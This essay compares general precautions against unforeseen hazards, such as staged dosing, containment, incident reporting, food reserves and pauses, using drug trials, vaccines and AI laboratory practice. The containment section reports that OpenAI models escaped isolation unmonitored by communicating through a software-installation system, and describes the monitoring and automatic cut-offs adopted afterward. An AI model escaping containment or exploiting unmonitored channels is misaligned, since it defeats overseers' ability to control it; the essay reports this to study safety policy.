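In March 2006 doctors in London gave a new antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers in quick succession. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had not harmed monkeys. All six suffered organ failure within a day or so, though they survived. A group of experts then advised doctors testing such a drug to give it to one person first and wait. This rule would probably have spared five of the six without anyone needing to know why the drug was dangerous.

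Ten years later, doctors in Rennes, France, tested a drug called BIA 10-2474 and did raise the dose in stages. The lower doses caused no serious problems. One man in the group that took the highest repeated dose went to hospital and later died. Raising the dose in stages is useful only if staff stop at the first sign of harm, but they gave the others in his group another dose on the morning after he was admitted, and several of them also fell seriously ill.

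The main drawback of this approach is delay. A product would grow from ten users to ten billion in nine tenfold steps. If harm appears within a month, a company could wait a month after each step and finish in nine months. If it had to wait 14 years each time, the longest that leukaemia took to appear after gene therapy, it would need 126 years.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run while it trained smaller models and studied how they behaved. Starting small makes sense if problems grow gradually with size. But an early stage can mislead people, as the Mike test misled the planners of Castle Bravo, and it can miss dangers that appear only at scale, as in the Hugging Face attack. Physicists cannot start small with a danger like vacuum decay, because a single event would be enough to cause disaster.

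### Containment by default

Containment doesn't require a theory of how the harm would occur, which is why the biologists at Asilomar relied on it. NASA also used containment in 1969, when it quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for 21 days in case they had brought back germs from the Moon. The quarantine was not very good, because the crew had to open the hatch in the Pacific to get out, which released cabin air that had been exposed to moon dust. NASA ended the practice after Apollo 14, once it had found no sign of life in the samples.

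Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has made isolation more or less the default for its riskier experiments, which it reports has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November 2026 plans, adds that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organizes the plans by the stages of a model's life, from sealed-off research through use inside the company to public release. Because the rules are based on these stages, they apply to every model, whether or not anyone has identified a particular danger.

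A sealed environment usually needs monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Before July 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every experiment in which models used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the model that escaped was not being monitored. So even a general precaution failed because OpenAI guessed wrong about where the danger was.

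There is less evidence that containment works than one might expect. Recombinant DNA research caused no epidemics, but the organisms were much less dangerous than people had feared, so the absence of epidemics doesn't show that containment prevented any. Laboratories have also failed to contain known germs. In 2003 and 2004, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS at work, and the Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one. Containment also blocks only the escape routes that somebody knows about. OpenAI's agents communicated through a system for installing software, which nobody had thought of as an escape route.

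### Reporting what goes wrong

Incident reporting can prevent further harm after the first cases appear. In 1998 American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants to a national database. Officials suspended the vaccine, and the maker withdrew it that October. The true risk was around one in 10,000. The trials, with about 10,000 vaccinated infants, had recorded five cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

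Incident reporting worked, but withdrawing the vaccine left children unprotected from the virus. The United States had no replacement until 2006, and in poor countries, where the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, the vaccine would have saved far more infants than it harmed.

Aviation has a broader system, through which NASA has since 1976 collected confidential reports from staff about anything that worried them, including near misses. People who promptly report their own mistakes get some protection from punishment. NASA has received more than two million reports. Flying has become far safer since then, though much of the improvement came from better aircraft and training.

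A reporting system helps more the sooner it reveals a harm. If the use of a product doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years. If the system reveals the harm after two years, people have only a sixteenth as much use to undo as they would after ten.

The new AI laws also require incident reports. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, New York allows 72 hours, and the EU code allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. But California defines a reportable incident by a list, and most of the items involve an injury, a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, or a loss of control. No one has to report a strange but harmless result. OpenAI says its internal plan covers a wider range of incidents and takes reports from employees, users, regulators and the press.

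The Hugging Face attack shows why outside reports matter. If Hugging Face had kept quiet to protect its reputation, OpenAI might have taken much longer to trace the attack to its own models.

### Protective technology and reserves

Differential technology development means putting protective technologies first. OpenAI did a small version of it in August 2026, when it gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to its new secure systems. Nobody has measured how much this kind of policy helps, and a wrong guess can do serious harm. In 2015, a funder who wanted to promote safer biology could have made a reasonable case for mirror cells, because respected scientists thought the cells would not interact with the rest of life. The policy would then have sped up the development of mirror cells, which those scientists now want to prevent.

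Reserves depend less on predicting the right danger, because they protect people against an effect whatever its cause. Stored food would help after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or a crop disease that nobody has heard of. The world normally keeps a few months' supply. An adult needs about 2,100 calories a day, or 0.6 kilograms of grain, so a year's supply for eight billion people would be around 1.75 billion tonnes. At an assumed price of $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $440 billion, excluding storage.

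Governments could start with measures that would cost a tiny fraction of that, such as plans for rationing and for switching farms to hardier crops. Food reserves would be useful even without unforeseen hazards, since known causes also lead to famines. But they wouldn't help against a harm that didn't affect crops.

### Pauses

A pause is the most drastic general precaution and the hardest to begin. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory did. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, after one serious incident and evidence that Astra might have crossed a threshold named in a list of known dangers. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that much research involving Astra or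 cyberattacks also stayed on hold until it could meet a tougher security standard.

A rule to pause all work whenever an experiment gives an odd result would be impractical. If a laboratory ran 1,000 experiments a year and 5 per cent gave odd results, two-week pauses for each would add up to 100 weeks a year. Managers would soon decide that most odd results didn't count, and the rule would no longer protect anyone.

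Ending a pause can be difficult, because the evidence for doing so has to come from somewhere other than the stopped work. The biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 planned to replace it with rules at a conference the following February. The US government had a less definite plan in October 2014, when it paused funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, of which ten were later allowed to continue and the rest waited until December 2017.

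Anthropic's worry about careless competitors applies here too. If a careful company pauses alone, the most reckless one may make the dangerous discovery first. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but a much weaker objection to a two-week pause to fix a laboratory, which may only slightly reduce the company's lead. The objection also depends on the careful company handling the discovery better, and there is less reason to expect that when the hazard is unforeseen.

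### How a danger gets onto a list

Every danger now on a list was once unknown. People had to notice it, work out its mechanism and find a way to measure it before they could write a rule. Immunologists and ecologists did this for mirror organisms by reasoning alone. In the Hugging Face case, an accident came first, and OpenAI made isolation and wider monitoring mandatory within weeks. General precautions are useful mainly before a rule exists, when they limit the damage and make it more likely that someone notices the danger.

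Organizations also remove dangers from their lists. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA when the fears proved exaggerated, which let people turn their attention to other dangers. OpenAI set a worse precedent when it removed persuasion from its list because it didn't fit the definition, not because anyone had shown it to be harmless.

A list of known dangers can include an entry for unknown ones. In February 2018 the World Health Organization published a list of the diseases that most urgently needed research. Along with Ebola, SARS and a few others, it included "Disease X", meaning a serious epidemic caused by a germ not yet known to make people ill. Nobody could make a vaccine for Disease X, but the entry gave funders a reason to pay for methods that could quickly produce one for almost any virus. Covid appeared less than two years later. Scientists in China published the genetic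 sequence of the virus in January 2020, and an American volunteer received the first dose of an experimental vaccine about 65 days later.

The blank entry on the list of diseases contributed little to the Covid vaccines, because researchers had been working on them for years and already knew from SARS and MERS which part of a coronavirus to target. Covid was also a fairly easy surprise to prepare for, since it was caused by a new member of a family of viruses that specialists were watching. A blank entry on a list of diseases can remind doctors to expect another disease, but it would not have prompted anyone to ask what was happening to the ozone layer.
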